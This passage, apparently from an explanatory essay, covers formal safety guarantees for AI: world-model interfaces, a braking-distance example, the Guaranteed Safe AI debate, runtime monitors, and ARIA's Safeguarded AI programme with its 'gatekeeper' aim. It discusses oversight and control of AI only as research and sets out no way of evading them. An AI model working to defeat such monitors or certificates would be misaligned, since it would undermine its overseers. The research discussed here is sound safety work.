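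2. An interface specifies the units, coordinates, time and uncertainty of each entry, and the conditions under which the entry should be reliable.
3. Symbolic reasoning and planning work from these entries instead of the model's internal values.
4. During operation, the Simplex arrangement provides a fallback.

Suppose the interface guarantees that every pedestrian within 40 m appears in the list, with a distance error of at most 0.5 m and a delay of at most 0.2 seconds. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop, and it can travel another 2 m during the delay. Allowing for the 0.5 m error, the car stops before reaching a stationary pedestrian if it starts full braking when the reported distance is 8.75 m or more. As with a perception contract, the calculation doesn't involve the network.

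The guarantees depend on the symbolic world model meeting its interface specifications. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the planner chooses an action that is correct only for a scene without that pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions can make the model wrong, and that the specifications alone don't guarantee its accuracy. Engineers still need evidence that the model meets them, for example from the error bounds used for perception contracts.

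Foundation models can also help write the specifications, and might extract requirements from documents or suggest missing assumptions. Zheng and colleagues want separate checks of the results, for instance whether the requirements contradict each other and whether they match the system's observed behaviour. Their proposal is a research agenda, so it doesn't yet show that this architecture can match the abilities of a robot whose foundation model chooses the actions directly. A fixed list of object types could leave out something the robot needs to know, such as that a floor is slippery.

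### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof certificate others can check. Together they provide a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The cruise control proof has the same structure, with the equations of motion as its world model. The paper also argues that this approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

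Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he says, it would be very hard to get accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions for strong guarantees.

Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. Conformance testing supports part of this reply, since a model doesn't have to be complete if its error is small compared with the margin. For example, engineers can show that a car can stop in 50 m without a full theory of rubber, because they know which distances and speeds to measure. For a requirement such as "this AI system will not cause a disaster", they may not know which variables the model should contain, and without knowing that, they can't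 measure its error.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem, because its supporters still have to convince others that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong.

Suppose a certificate limits the probability of harm to one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall limit on the probability of harm is then about 1%, and improving the certificate to one in a billion hardly changes it.

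Supporters can answer that threat modelling also relies on beliefs about the world, and that a written model lets other people find and test those beliefs. Ammann's plan includes models that give ranges of probabilities when no single figure is justified, and monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. Monitoring is useful because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and a monitor can detect some of the cases where it is wrong. One critic in the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooks this when saying that monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. The same critic makes a stronger point in doubting that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful, since tools already have difficulty with this on plants with four state variables.

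The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on applications. One team is studying how learning agents could coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Grid operators have not adopted such agents because the agents lack safety guarantees.

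ARIA has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part because general AI models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon provide many of the abilities it had planned to fund. According to Ammann, who has since replaced him, £18 million went to verification tools instead.

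ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority. First-round projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA attributes the decision to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure to model physical systems, so it doesn't settle the dispute with the critics. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology. It is also an easier place to start, because people designed the computers that run verified software, whereas a model of a power grid or a car has to be fitted to measurements.

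Ammann still plans to return to physical systems as the tools mature, for example with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller covered by a joint safety certificate. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to test such a certificate on a real machine.
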